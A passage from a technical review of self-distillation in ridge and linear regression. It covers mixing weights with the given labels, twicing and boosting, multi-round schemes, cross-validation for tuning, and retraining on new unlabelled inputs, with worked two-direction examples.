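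Dang and colleagues show that the identity also holds for kernel ridge regression, which can fit nonlinear functions, and for ridge regression with other quadratic penalties, such as those that penalise roughness. *Optimal Self-Distillation for Rectified Flow via Linear Probing* (Roy, Mukherjee and Patil, 2026) extends it to rectified flows, generative models that turn random noise into images or other data by moving each point along a learned velocity field. Fitting that field is a regression problem with squared error, so the formula for ξ* and the sign rule carry over unchanged if the features are fixed and the penalty is a ridge penalty. The guarantee covers the error in the velocities. For the generated samples, it improves only an upper bound on the distance between their distribution and the true one.

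### Negative weights and twicing

Statisticians have used a negative weight since the 1970s. With ξ = −1, the student's targets are twice the given labels minus the teacher's predictions, which equals the labels plus the teacher's residuals. This is the residual correction from the previous section. John Tukey proposed it in 1977, and it is usually called twicing, according to *L2 boosting in kernel regression* (2009).

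*Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2008) explains twicing as a correction for bias. A fit that shrinks too much leaves some of the signal in its residuals, and the average residual at each input is the bias with its sign reversed. Twicing smooths the residuals to estimate the bias, then subtracts that estimate from the original fit.

The share that twicing keeps along a direction is 2h − h², which equals 1 − (1 − h)². Repeating the correction on each new set of residuals gives L2 boosting. After m fits, counting the first, the two procedures keep these shares:

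- pure distillation: hᵐ
- L2 boosting: 1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

After m fits, distillation keeps the m-th power of the share that a single fit keeps, while boosting leaves out the m-th power of the share that a single fit removes. Pure distillation therefore ends at zero, whereas boosting ends at the given labels with all of their noise, so both have to be stopped in time. Cornillon and co-workers show this for boosting with 50 noisy points from a sine curve and a first fit so smooth that it is nearly constant. After 500 corrections the fit is very close to the true curve, but after 100,000 it has deteriorated.

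In the example with the signal in the weak direction, twicing raises the retained shares from 90 and 50 per cent to 99 and 75 per cent. With the best weight, −1.5, the student adds one and a half times the fit to the residuals, rather than adding it once as in twicing. It then keeps 88 per cent of the weak component, close to the ideal 91 per cent, but also 104 per cent of the strong component. Because the strong component is pure noise, this slight amplification keeps the student's error at 1.99, while a well-chosen ridge penalty reaches 1.89.

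Large negative weights can remove much of the excess error caused by an extreme penalty. Dang and colleagues calculate the best student's error when the numbers of examples and features are both very large, the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the true coefficients have no preferred direction. Suppose there is one feature for every five examples and the signal has twice the variance of the noise. As the penalty tends to infinity, the teacher's predictions shrink to zero, and its error, including unavoidable noise, is 146 per cent above the lowest possible. The best student's error is only 20 per cent above it, because the teacher's tiny predictions are still roughly proportional to useful ones, and a huge negative weight scales them back up. As the penalty tends to zero, the teacher's error is 2.7 per cent above the lowest possible and the best student's is about 0.01 per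 cent above.

Negative weights undo regularisation safely in ridge regression because every shrinkage factor lies between 0 and 1, so repeated corrections approach the labels without overshooting. With some other smoothers, the corrections can diverge. Cornillon and co-workers prove this for nearest-neighbour averaging, which predicts the mean label of the closest training examples, and their plots show the fit diverging within five steps.

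### When the best student beats the best ridge model

The error curve has zero slope at the best ridge penalty, λ*, so a teacher with that penalty has ξ* = 0 and its best student is a copy of it. Any student that beats the best ridge model must come from a teacher with a worse penalty.

Das and Sanghavi give a condition under which such a student exists. For each pair of directions, let j be the one with the larger singular value and k the other. The condition is

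Σ w × (sⱼ² − sₖ²) × (bⱼ² − bₖ²) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs and w is a positive weight that depends on the two singular values and λ*. A pair adds a positive term if the stronger direction has the larger true coefficient and a negative term if the weaker one does. The condition therefore holds whenever the true coefficients get smaller in size from the strongest direction to the weakest.

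They argue that real data often come close to this, because usually only a few singular values are large. The condition holds for any coefficients in the remaining directions if the coefficients decrease in size across those few strong directions, the other singular values are small enough, and there is enough noise. But the coefficients need not decrease in that order, even across the strong directions.

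They also prove that there are cases with no gain. One example has two directions with singular values 1 and 1/2 and equal true coefficients. At every noise level, the lowest error any student can reach equals the error of the best ridge model. This is expected because both directions have the same ideal penalty.

Another of their examples keeps the same two directions and coefficients but adds 98 weaker directions with no signal. The best student now beats the best ridge model at all three noise levels they tried. A single penalty no longer suits every direction, because the ones with no signal should be shrunk as much as possible.

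Dang and colleagues replace the condition on coefficients with a test on the shape of the error curve. The best student beats the best ridge model if, at λ*,

D < λ*² R″(λ*) / 2,

where R″ measures how sharply the error curve bends. To see where this comes from, move the teacher's penalty a small distance δ away from λ*. The teacher's error rises by about R″δ²/2. The slope there is about R″δ, so the best student recovers λ*²R″²δ²/(4D). The student ends up below the best ridge error if it recovers more than the teacher lost, and that simplifies to the test.

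The test covers only penalties close to λ*, so passing it proves that a gain exists, but failing it does not rule out a gain at a distant penalty. Unlike Das and Sanghavi's condition, it does not require the true pattern to be linear, and it works for error on new inputs.

In the two-direction example, the test passes when the signal is in the strong direction, where D is 0.24 and the right-hand side is 0.32. It narrowly fails when the signal is in the weak direction, where D is 0.094 and the right-hand side is 0.092. The example is small enough that we can also search every combination of λ and ξ, and with the signal in the weak direction, none gets below the best ridge error of 1.89.

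A student that keeps between 0 and 100 per cent of the weak component keeps at least as much of the strong component as the ridge fit that keeps the same amount of the weak one. This holds whether ξ is positive or negative, so for these students mixing can only shift the fit towards the strong component relative to ridge. The shift helps if the strong direction contains the signal and hurts if it contains only noise.

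The tilt can reduce error a lot. With the signal in the strong direction, a teacher with λ = 0.1 has an error of 1.81, while its best student reaches 0.92. For comparison, the best ridge model reaches 1.10, early stopping reaches 0.96, and using the best possible share in each direction gives 0.91. The best student puts a weight of about 10.4 on the teacher's predictions and therefore −9.4 on the given labels. Any weight on the predictions between about 8.3 and 12.5 still beats early stopping, but a search restricted to weights between 0 and 1 would miss this range.

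Dang and colleagues show that if the true coefficients are random and favour no direction, the best student improves on ridge regression at every penalty except λ*, where the two perform equally well.

### Choosing the mixing weight from the training data

The formula for ξ* contains the slope of a test-error curve that nobody can observe. Dang and colleagues estimate this slope from the training data with generalised cross-validation, an old method that corrects for a model's errors being smaller on its training data than on new data.

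The correction uses the effective degrees of freedom, which for ridge regression is the sum of the shrinkage factors. It is roughly the number of coefficients that the model is free to fit. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Fit the teacher, then fit the purely distilled model to its predictions.
2. Subtract each model's predictions from the given labels to get two sets of residuals.
3. Divide each set by 1 − df/n, where n is the number of examples and df is the sum of h for the teacher and the sum of h² for the purely distilled model.
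4. Call the corrected residuals r for the teacher and q for the purely distilled model, and set ξ to the mean of r(r − q) divided by the mean of (r − q)².

Step 4 averages the two models, using the weight that gives the smallest corrected squared error. The procedure needs no held-out data and only one fit beyond the teacher. Dang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true ξ* as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. The proof applies when new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. If they come from a different distribution, the formula for ξ* still holds, but the training residuals don't measure the error on that distribution.

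They compare this with ordinary cross-validation, which they describe as training a new student for every candidate weight. Ridge regression doesn't require this retraining, because each student is a weighted average of the same two models. The more important advantage of their method is that it can use every example for fitting.

The same corrected residuals could be used to choose λ, which would remove most of the need for a student. Dang and colleagues reply that the best λ can be hard to find, citing work from 2021 showing that the cross-validation error of ridge regression can have several local minima in λ. A search may therefore settle on the wrong one, whereas the error as a function of ξ has only one minimum. Still, in a ridge problem of moderate size, a single matrix decomposition makes it possible to try hundreds of penalties with little computation. The shortcut is more valuable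 when each fit takes a lot of computation, or when the curvature test passes and a student can still improve on the best λ.

For neural networks, Roy and colleagues suggest training the teacher and the purely distilled network once each, then averaging their outputs with a weight ξ chosen on held-out data. Averaging keeps the error exactly quadratic in ξ, so with the ideal weight the average cannot be worse than the teacher. But the identity with the derivative in λ no longer applies, so neither the sign rule nor a strict gain is guaranteed. A network trained on the mixed targets may also differ from the average of the two networks, because a neural network's predictions are not linear in its training targets.

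## Theory: several rounds that mix predictions with the given labels

Many rounds of self-distillation with the same mixing weight end up at an ordinary ridge fit. Using a well-chosen weight for each round can do much better than any ridge fit, but choosing those weights takes detailed knowledge of the signal.

### The same weight in every round

Borup and Andersen give the original labels a fixed weight α, between 0 and 1, and the latest predictions the remaining 1 − α. To see where this leads, take ridge regression with the same inputs and the same λ in every round, and follow one data direction with shrinkage factor h. Let g be the share of the labels' component that the current model keeps. The next targets contain a share α + (1 − α)g of that component, and the next fit keeps h of it:

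new g = h × [α + (1 − α)g].

Round 0 keeps h. Applying the rule t times gives a geometric series with ratio q = (1 − α)h:

g after round t = αh × (1 + q + q² + … + qᵗ⁻¹) + qᵗh.

Since q is below 1, the last term vanishes as t grows and the series tends to αh/(1 − q). Putting in h = d/(d + λ), where d is the direction's eigenvalue, turns this limit into

d / (d + λ/α).

This is the shrinkage factor of ordinary ridge regression with penalty λ/α. Infinitely many rounds therefore give the same result as one fit to the given labels with a larger penalty, and Borup and Andersen prove that this also holds for the predictions at new inputs. The penalty is finite when α is above zero, so the predictions don't decay to zero. The gap to the limit shrinks by a factor of q each round, and in their experiments fewer than ten rounds were usually enough to close it.

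The next table shows the total error in the two-direction example with λ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the limit is ridge regression with λ = 2.

| Where the signal is | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Weak direction | 3.56 | 4.78 | 5.12 | 5.20 | 5.22 |

With pure distillation, the error in both rows would end at 10. The given labels prevent that, but they don't make later rounds useful. When the signal is in the strong direction, the error is lowest after one round, slightly below the best ridge model's 1.10. The error in the limit can't be below 1.10, because the limit is itself a ridge model.

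Mixing in the given labels also stops the model from favouring the strong directions more with every round. Borup and Andersen show that with a fixed α between 0 and 1, the ratio of the strong direction's retained share to the weak one's need not grow every round. In the example, it rises from 1.8 to 2.46 by round 4, then falls towards 2.45.

A weight α between 0 and 1 can only raise the penalty, so it cannot repair a teacher that already shrinks too much. Dang and colleagues compared 20 rounds at the best fixed weight in this range with a single round whose weight ξ could take any value. The free weight mattered most for over-regularised teachers, which need a negative ξ.

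A fixed weight α above 1 lowers the penalty, but the series converges only if α is below 1 + 1/h in every direction, a limit of 2.11 in the example. The lowest penalty that endless rounds can match there is therefore about 0.47. When the signal is in the weak direction, the best penalty is about 0.11, which would require α of about 9. At that value, the component along the strong direction changes sign and grows about sevenfold each round.

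### A different weight in every round

In the anchored mixing of Pareek and colleagues, every round has its own mixing weight, which can take any value, and λ stays the same throughout. After two rounds with weights ξ₁ and ξ₂, the share kept along a direction is

h × [1 − ξ₂ + ξ₂ × h × (1 − ξ₁ + ξ₁h)].

Multiplied out, this is a polynomial in h. After k rounds it has the form

a₀h + a₁h² + … + aₖhᵏ⁺¹,

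where the coefficients add up to 1. The power hⁱ⁺¹ is what i rounds of pure distillation keep, so the final student is a weighted sum of the teacher and the purely distilled models after 1, 2, …, k rounds. Some of the coefficients can be negative. Pareek and colleagues also considered letting each student learn from all earlier models instead of only the latest one, and proved that this adds no further possibilities.

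No choice of weights can reduce the error below a certain limit. The best share for a direction is energy/(energy + σ²), which leaves an error of σ² × energy/(energy + σ²) in that direction. The sum of these errors over all directions is a lower bound for every method that multiplies each direction's component by a fixed share, including ridge regression and stopped gradient descent. In the two-direction example, the bound is 10/11, or about 0.91.

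Pareek and colleagues prove that r rounds can reach this bound if the data have rank r, meaning r directions with nonzero singular values, and those values all differ. For any weights, the polynomial equals 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1. To reach the bound, it must also equal the best share at each of the r shrinkage factors, which makes r + 2 conditions. After r rounds the polynomial has degree r + 1 and so r + 2 coefficients, and exactly one such polynomial passes through r + 2 points with different values of h. Converting its coefficients into mixing weights involves divisions that can fail for some values of λ, but the theorem guarantees that at least one λ works. More than r rounds cannot lower the error further.

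In the example with the signal in the strong direction, the weights that reach the bound are about −1.14 in round 1 and 4.63 in round 2. The first round undoes most of the teacher's shrinkage, so the model keeps 100 per cent of the labels' component along the strong direction and 78 per cent along the weak one. The second round's targets are 4.63 times these predictions minus 3.63 times the given labels. Along the weak direction, 4.63 × 0.784 − 3.63 is zero, so the noise there cancels. Along the strong direction, the targets contain 101 per cent of the labels' component. The fit keeps 90 per cent of that, which gives the ideal 91 per cent of the labels' component.

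The next table compares the lowest errors of the teacher and students at λ = 1 and of the ridge model at its best λ.

| Where the signal is | Teacher | Best single round | Best two rounds | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.16 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Weak direction | 3.56 | 1.99 | 0.91 | 1.89 |

The second round matters most when the signal is in the weak direction, because no single round beats the best ridge model there. For a signal in the strong direction, one round with a smaller λ already comes close to the bound. Unlike the earlier methods, two rounds can keep the weak component and discard the strong one.

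However, those two rounds need different weights, about −1.80 and −16.2. Using the weights for a strong signal when the signal is weak, or the other way round, removes all of the signal and keeps most of the noise. This gives an error of 10.83, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The bound of 0.91 is therefore what someone who knew the true coefficients could achieve, since the training inputs alone don't determine which weights to use.

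### How large the gain can be, and when it vanishes

The main result of Pareek and colleagues is a family of problems in which r rounds reduce the error by a factor proportional to r. In these problems, all of the signal is in one direction, it is strong compared with the noise, and the singular values differ without being very far apart. Ridge regression needs a small penalty to keep the signal, but a small penalty also keeps nearly all the noise in the other r − 1 directions. Its error is at least 0.98rσ² for any penalty. With r rounds the error is at most σ², because the polynomial can be near 1 at one shrinkage factor and zero at the others. In simulations with singular values from 1 down to 0.8 or 0.5, the advantage over the best ridge model grew in proportion to r.

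The proven advantage over a single round is much weaker. By the theorem, one round leaves an error of at least about 0.0019rσ², so r rounds are guaranteed to do better only if the rank is above roughly 517. The true gap may be much larger, but the factor of r shows only how the advantage grows with the rank, not how large it is.

The signal does not have to be in the strongest direction. Any single direction will do, as the weak-signal row of the table illustrates. But the gain disappears completely in two cases:

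- **All singular values are equal.** Every direction then has the same shrinkage factor h, so any polynomial in h gives them all the same share. Ridge regression can produce any share between 0 and 1 by changing λ, so it does as well as any number of rounds.
- **The true coefficients are equal in size.** One penalty then suits every direction, so ridge regression already reaches the lower bound.

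When singular values are nearly equal, the bound can still be reached, but only with huge weights, because the polynomial has to change steeply between two neighbouring points. Suppose the squared singular values in the example were 9 and 8 instead of 9 and 1, with the signal still in the first direction. The weights that reach 0.91 would be about −1.11 and 737. An error of 1 per cent in the first weight would raise the total error to 6.3, compared with 1.70 for the teacher. In a simulation with four directions, Pareek and colleagues also found that the best weights grew as they moved the singular values closer together. The largest theoretical gains over ridge regression come from problems with similar singular values, so they are also the hardest to obtain in practice.

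### New inputs and many features

The results of Pareek and colleagues are about error at the training inputs. New inputs add a difficulty because the directions in the training data are only estimates of the directions along which the features really vary. These estimates can be poor when there are about as many features as examples.

*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) studies this case for a linear truth, with the numbers of examples and features growing in proportion. It compares methods that multiply the component along each data direction by an amount that depends smoothly on that direction's singular value. In the main model, the features have the same variance in all directions except s, called spikes, where the variance is larger. The true coefficients have some component along every spike and some outside the spikes.

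Self-distillation provably needs exactly s rounds to reach the lowest error in this class. The number of rounds depends on the number of spikes, not on the rank, which may be in the thousands. At its best, self-distillation has strictly lower error than ridge regression with any penalty or gradient descent stopped after any finite number of steps.

To reach this optimum, each round needs its own penalty as well as its own weight, which is more freedom than Pareek and colleagues allow. Of the s + 1 penalties, exactly s are negative. The training objective may have no minimum when the penalty is negative, so Lecoiu and colleagues define such a round by the algebraic solution instead. They also show that the best method equals a weighted sum of s + 1 ridge fits to the given labels, each with a different penalty. One could compute that sum directly, without distillation.

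If every round uses the same penalty, any finite number of rounds is strictly worse than the optimum in the spiked model. But the error of the best student approaches the optimum as the number of rounds grows, for any fixed positive penalty and for much more general patterns of feature variance. This is because each additional round raises the polynomial degree by one, and polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous curve.

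If there are no spikes, ridge regression with the right penalty is already optimal. The singular values of the training data then differ only by chance, and the signal does not tend to be larger along some data directions than others. This is close to the case of equal coefficients above.

### Choosing the weights from data

The best weights depend on the true coefficients and the noise, so they have to be estimated. A grid search soon becomes impractical because each round adds another weight. Pareek and colleagues instead use the fact that the expected error is quadratic in the coefficients a₁, …, aₖ, so they can determine the quadratic from a few measurements and solve for its minimum.

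The best weight for one round can be found by training students with ξ = −1, 0 and 1, measuring each one's error on validation data, and drawing the parabola through the three points. If the parabola is Aξ² + 2Bξ + C, the best weight is −B/A. Two rounds need six measurements, since a quadratic in two variables has six coefficients, and k rounds need (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. The procedure has to be repeated for each candidate λ. Pareek and colleagues note that this is feasible only when training takes little compute, and they used it for up to two rounds on real data.

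For ridge regression, the final student is a weighted sum of the teacher and k purely distilled models, so it is enough to fit those k + 1 models and find the weighted sum that best predicts the validation labels. This is an ordinary least squares problem with the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Because the k + 1 models make very similar predictions, the regression tends to give large weights of opposite sign that partly fit the noise in the validation labels.

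Lecoiu and colleagues limit this danger by capping the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They estimate the error from the training data with generalised cross-validation, extending the correction used in the one-round method. Mistakes in these estimates can grow by a factor of up to the square of that sum. In the example with squared singular values of 9 and 8, the sum is about 3,100, so its square is nearly ten million. Lecoiu and colleagues prove that if the cap and the number of rounds both grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of examples, the error of the selected model approaches the optimum or goes below it. One fixed λ is enough for this guarantee. The proof concerns very large samples, so it doesn't establish how many rounds are safe with a few hundred examples.

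### Tuning the rounds together or one at a time

Later rounds of pure distillation can hurt because every weight is fixed at ξ = 1, which leaves no way to cancel a harmful round. When the weights are free, k rounds can reproduce the result of k − 1 rounds, because setting the first weight to zero makes the first student a copy of the teacher and the remaining rounds can proceed as before. The best error with k rounds therefore cannot be higher than the best with k − 1. It may not be lower either, since nothing improves after r rounds or in the two cases where ridge regression already reaches the bound. Pareek and colleagues' claim that more rounds always improve the model if the weights are optimal is therefore slightly too strong.

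This argument requires choosing all the weights together to suit the final model. Tuning each round's weight in turn and then fixing it is more natural. Borup and Andersen do this, using a formula for the weight that minimises the current round's error on validation data. Each round after the first needs two fits, one to the teacher's predictions alone and one to the mixed targets. In their sine-curve example, the fit hardly changed after round 1, and the weights were nearly constant from round 2 onwards.

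Whether tuning one round at a time is safe depends on which labels the predictions are mixed with. Dang and colleagues prove that the error never rises with recursive mixing, which mixes the predictions with the previous round's targets. A weight of zero leaves those targets unchanged and returns the previous model, so the best weight does at least as well. The sign rule for one round applies again at each round, with the previous targets in place of the given labels.

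With anchored mixing, where the predictions are mixed with the original labels, a weight of zero returns the first teacher. In general no weight returns the previous model, so even the student trained with the best weight may be worse than its teacher. Dang and colleagues show this in plots for real regression data, and it also happens in the two-direction example. The next table gives the total error when λ = 1 and the signal lies in the strong direction.

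| How the weights are chosen | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, one round at a time | 1.160 | 1.071 | 1.093 | 1.098 |
| Recursive, one round at a time | 1.160 | 1.071 | 1.066 | 1.065 |
| Anchored, two rounds together | 1.160 | 1.619 | 0.909 | – |

In the first row, the error rises in round 2 even though the weight is the best available. The weights then settle near ξ = 0.43, and a constant weight leads to ridge regression with penalty λ/(1 − ξ), here about 1.75. The tuned chain therefore ends up at a ridge model slightly worse than the best one. The nearly constant weights in the sine experiment suggest that the same happened there.

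Recursive mixing avoids the rise but gains almost nothing after round 1, because each round moves the shares along a line to its lowest point, and the next line has almost the same direction. Recursive mixing could also reach 0.909 in two rounds, with weights of 2 and about −2.63, but neither weight is the best for its own round.

Choosing the anchored weights together gives the lowest error by far, although the first student is much worse than the teacher. That student helps only because it keeps the strong and weak components in the right proportions for the second round to cancel the noise. The first round's error is therefore a poor guide to whether the full chain will work, and stopping after that round is worse than not distilling at all.

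## Theory: each round labels new inputs

Retraining can regularise a model even when no round uses a penalty, as long as each round uses new inputs. Wu and colleagues analyse this for linear regression with more features than examples. The first model trains on n examples with noisy labels. In every later round, the current model labels n new inputs, with no noise added, and the next model trains only on those examples.

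In the simplest version of their model, the penalty tends to zero. With p features and fewer than p examples, many sets of coefficients reproduce the labels exactly, and the fitted model uses the smallest set. Refitting it to its own predictions on the same inputs would change nothing, because its coefficients are already the smallest that give those predictions. Refitting it to its predictions on new inputs generally does change the coefficients, because a smaller set can give the same predictions there.

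### How new inputs remove noise and signal

The n new inputs span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. Their labels contain no information about the teacher's coefficients in the other p − n dimensions, so the smallest solution is zero there. The student's coefficients are therefore the teacher's coefficients projected onto this subspace. The next round projects them again, onto a different random subspace.

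Suppose the features have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is v. Wu and colleagues call this direction a spike and v its strength. Suppose also that all the signal lies along the spike, with true coefficient b.

Noise in the first labels causes coefficient errors spread over all p dimensions. Projecting these errors onto a random n-dimensional subspace leaves about n/p of their squared length, so each round roughly halves it when there are twice as many features as examples.

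The signal fades more slowly. The inputs vary a lot along the strong direction, so the subspace they span lies close to it. On average, the projection keeps this share of the coefficient:

h = v/(v + τ), where τ = p/n − 1.

The factor h has the same form as the shrinkage factor in ridge regression, with τ in place of the penalty. When p = 2n, a direction with variance v = 25 keeps 96 per cent of its coefficient, while a direction with variance 1 keeps half.

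The projection also tilts the estimate slightly, moving part of the signal into other directions. This part acts as new random error with squared length h(1 − h) times the square of the current coefficient. Each round therefore creates some error even though the teacher's labels contain no added noise.

In the limit of many features and examples, the excess risk after round t is the sum of two terms:

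lost signal: Lₜ = v b² (1 − hᵗ⁺¹)²

random error: Vₜ = (n/p) Vₜ₋₁ + h(1 − h) × (b hᵗ)²

The random error starts at V₀ = σ²/τ + h(1 − h)b². It tends to zero as the rounds continue, while the lost signal grows towards vb², the error from predicting zero everywhere.

The next table shows both terms for v = 25, p = 2n, b² = 1 and σ² = 1.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
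| Lost signal | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Random error | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Round 1 removes 0.48 of random error and adds 0.11 of error from lost signal. Round 3 removes only 0.12, because less random error is left, and adds 0.22. By round 5 the total error is 1.18, higher than that of the first fit, and it eventually approaches 25.

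### When the error does not fall and then rise

The U-shaped error curve needs the signal to fade more slowly than the noise. If all directions have variance 1, both fade at the same rate, and the formulas reduce to

error after round t = b² + (n/p)ᵗ⁺¹ × [σ²p/(p − n) − b²].

The error then moves steadily towards b², the error from predicting zero. More rounds help only if the first fit was worse than predicting zero, and they never do better than predicting zero. (The paper's appendix prints a different formula for this case, but it conflicts with the paper's main theorem, which gives the one above.)

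Retraining also helps only if the first labels are noisy enough. In the example with v = 25, the error rises from the first round if the noise variance is below about 0.24. If each round has at least as many inputs as features, an unpenalised student copies its teacher exactly, so the error never changes.

With several strong directions, the lost signal is the sum of the losses along each one. After three rounds with p = 2n, a direction with variance 25 keeps 85 per cent of its coefficient, one with variance 4 keeps 41 per cent, and one with variance 1 keeps 6 per cent. Wu, Yang and Sun write in *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, that directions with more of the true signal last longer. But in these formulas the share kept depends only on the variance of the features, so a large true coefficient in a low-variance direction fades as fast as the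 noise does.

The error also falls and then rises outside the spiked model. In one simulation, the i-th feature had variance 1/i, only the first ten features mattered, and each of 50 rounds used 500 new inputs. The error closely followed the paper's general formula. Wu and colleagues also report U-shaped curves for neural networks.

### Comparison with tuned ridge regression

In simulations, Wu and colleagues find that the best round has a lower error than ridge regression with the best penalty once the spike is strong enough. They leave a proof for future work. In the example with v = 25, ridge regression is better, with an error of 0.44 against 0.62 for round 2. If we raise v and keep the other values fixed, we calculate from the formulas that the best round starts to beat ridge regression at about v = 420.

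Repeated projection has a lower error than ridge for very strong spikes because the noise falls exponentially with the number of rounds. With p = 2n, t rounds divide the noise by 2ᵗ, while the lost signal grows only as (t + 1)²/v. Dividing the noise by k with ridge requires a penalty proportional to √k, which loses much more signal. As v increases, the best ridge error falls roughly as 1/√v, whereas the error at the best round falls almost as fast as 1/v.

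The comparison favours self-distillation in one respect, because five rounds use 5n inputs beyond the n labelled examples used to fit the ridge model. Those inputs are unlabelled, but they show which directions have high variance, and another method could use that information too.

### Choosing when to stop

To find the best round from the data, Wu and colleagues estimate the error of each one with an iterated form of generalised cross-validation, the method that Dang and colleagues use to choose a mixing weight. It needs only the original labelled examples and the projections from the later rounds. For each labelled example i, the corrected residual is

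(yᵢ − prediction in round t) + [aₜ/(1 − a₀)] × (yᵢ − prediction in round 0).

Here a₀ is the average change in a round-0 prediction when the label of the same example rises by 1, and aₜ is the corresponding change in the round-t prediction. The correction approximates leaving example i out of the first fit and then applying the same projections. For t = 0 it reduces to ordinary generalised cross-validation, which divides the residual by 1 − a₀.

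The rule is to calculate the mean squared corrected residual for every round and stop where it is lowest. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed round, this estimate converges to the excess risk plus σ² as the numbers of features and examples grow. Since σ² is the same for every round, it does not affect which round is chosen. The estimate can also help to choose the penalty of the first fit. Without a penalty, the first model reproduces its labels exactly, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero. In that case, Wu and colleagues use the correction's limit as the penalty tends to zero.

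In the example, stopping one round too early or too late matters little, because rounds 1 to 3 all have errors between 0.62 and 0.71. But stopping three rounds too late would remove the whole gain.

### Whether new inputs are better than the old ones

Dang and colleagues prove that, for one round in a simple model, a student that reuses the original inputs does at least as well at every penalty as one trained on new inputs, even though the teacher has already fitted the noise in the original labels. In their model, the features all have variance 1, the true coefficients favour no direction, and the number of new inputs equals the number of original ones. In each case they average the teacher and the purely distilled student with the best weight ξ.

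This happens because the teacher's noise is concentrated along directions in which the training inputs happened to vary little, and a second fit to the same inputs shrinks the teacher most along those directions. New inputs also have directions in which they vary little, but these are unrelated to the teacher's errors, so refitting on new inputs shrinks the teacher by about the same amount in every direction and adds random scatter.

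Dang and colleagues average the two models' predictions because mixing the losses is harder to analyse when the inputs differ. In that case, the student's error is no longer a quadratic function of ξ, and the link to the slope of the teacher's error curve no longer holds. In their simulations, reusing the inputs also tended to work better than mixing the losses with different inputs.

They do not settle what happens when there are many more new inputs than original ones. The case of unlimited new inputs is simple to analyse because the scatter vanishes. In their model, the purely distilled student's coefficients then equal the teacher's divided by 1 + λ, so mixing can only rescale the teacher.

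That is sometimes enough to reverse the ranking. With nine features for every ten examples, signal power and noise variance both equal to 1, and a penalty close to zero, the teacher's excess risk is 9. The best student on the original inputs reduces it to 4.3, while scaling the teacher's predictions to a tenth of their size reduces it to 0.9. The weakest data directions contain so much noise that a single mixing weight cannot correct them without making the others worse.

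Unlimited inputs can help more when the features have unequal variances, because the student shrinks along the true directions of the features instead of noisy estimates of them. A direction with variance v keeps the share v/(v + λ). In the example with v = 25, one such round with λ = 1 shrinks each direction as much, on average, as one of Wu and colleagues' rounds, but it leaves a quarter of the random error instead of about half. The total error is 0.40 instead of 0.69. Raising λ to 1.4 lowers the total error to 0.38, below the best ridge model's 0.44.

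Adding unlabelled inputs can therefore help more than adding rounds. This also requires a penalty, because an unpenalised student with enough inputs just reproduces its teacher's predictions.

### When a purely distilled student beats its teacher

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give exact conditions for one round of pure distillation on new inputs. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a student outperforms the weaker teacher that labelled its data. Like Dang and colleagues, they assume features of equal variance and true coefficients that favour no direction, but they let the teacher and student have different penalties and different numbers of inputs. Their result depends on the teacher's penalty:

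- **At or above its best value:** No student beats the teacher, whatever the student's penalty.
- **Below its best value, with more new inputs than features:** The student wins with any positive penalty that is small enough.
- **Below its best value, with fewer new inputs than features:** The student can win only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below its best value, and the student's penalty may have to lie within a certain range.

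A student with more inputs than features and almost no penalty is nearly a copy of its teacher. Raising its penalty slightly shrinks the coefficients a little further, which is what an under-regularised teacher needs. With fewer inputs than features, even an unpenalised student loses whole dimensions, so the teacher needs to have enough excess noise for that loss to be worthwhile. (The theorem prints the inequality for this last case the wrong way round, judging by the error formula from which it follows.)

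This agrees with the result for same-input rounds, where pure distillation never improves a teacher whose penalty is at or above its best value. With new inputs, however, the rule depends on the assumption of equal variances. In the example with v = 25, the best ridge model has an error of 0.44, and a student trained on its predictions with unlimited inputs and a penalty of 0.4 has an error of 0.39. The teacher had to use one penalty for all the directions it estimated from a limited sample, and the student can shrink the noise further while losing little signal.

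Moniri and Hassani also show that a student with a better-suited penalty can outperform a perfectly tuned teacher. Their student penalises one direction less than the others. If that direction is close enough to the true coefficients, the student outperforms the teacher for some penalties. But this requires information that the teacher did not have, such as features learned from other data, so it goes beyond self-distillation.

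In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) examine when a student trained on a teacher's labels outperforms the same model trained on true labels for the same inputs. This is a different question from whether the student outperforms the teacher. Their main results are for models without a penalty and allow the teacher to have any coefficients.

With more features than examples, they find that the ideal teacher generally differs from the true model. The student will keep only part of each coefficient, so the teacher should exaggerate the coefficients in high-variance directions. It should shrink those in low-variance directions, because the student learns little of them and the rest acts as noise. For example, if the i-th direction has variance 1/i² and there are 200 examples, the ideal teacher exaggerates roughly the first 127 coefficients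 and shrinks the others. A teacher that can only keep or drop each true coefficient should drop those after about the 198th.

These gains disappear if all variances are equal or if there are more examples than features. When the variances and the signal both follow power laws, even the ideal teacher does not change the exponent with which the error falls as the number of examples grows, though it does lower the error at each sample size.

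Building the ideal teacher requires the true coefficients, and an ordinary teacher may not resemble it. Ildiz and colleagues tested ordinary teachers by training a large pretrained image network on the predictions of three small ones. The large network outperformed its teachers every time, but it never matched the same network trained on the true labels.

### What the assumptions exclude

The theorems of Wu and colleagues require each round's inputs to be independent of all earlier ones. In practice, people often reuse one fixed pool of unlabelled data. The projections would then overlap, and with identical inputs and no penalty, every round after the first would leave the model unchanged. The theorems also don't cover filtering, where the student trains only on examples that the teacher labels with high confidence, because the selection depends on the teacher and the inputs are no longer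 a random sample. Wu and colleagues list both reused data and filtered labels as open problems.

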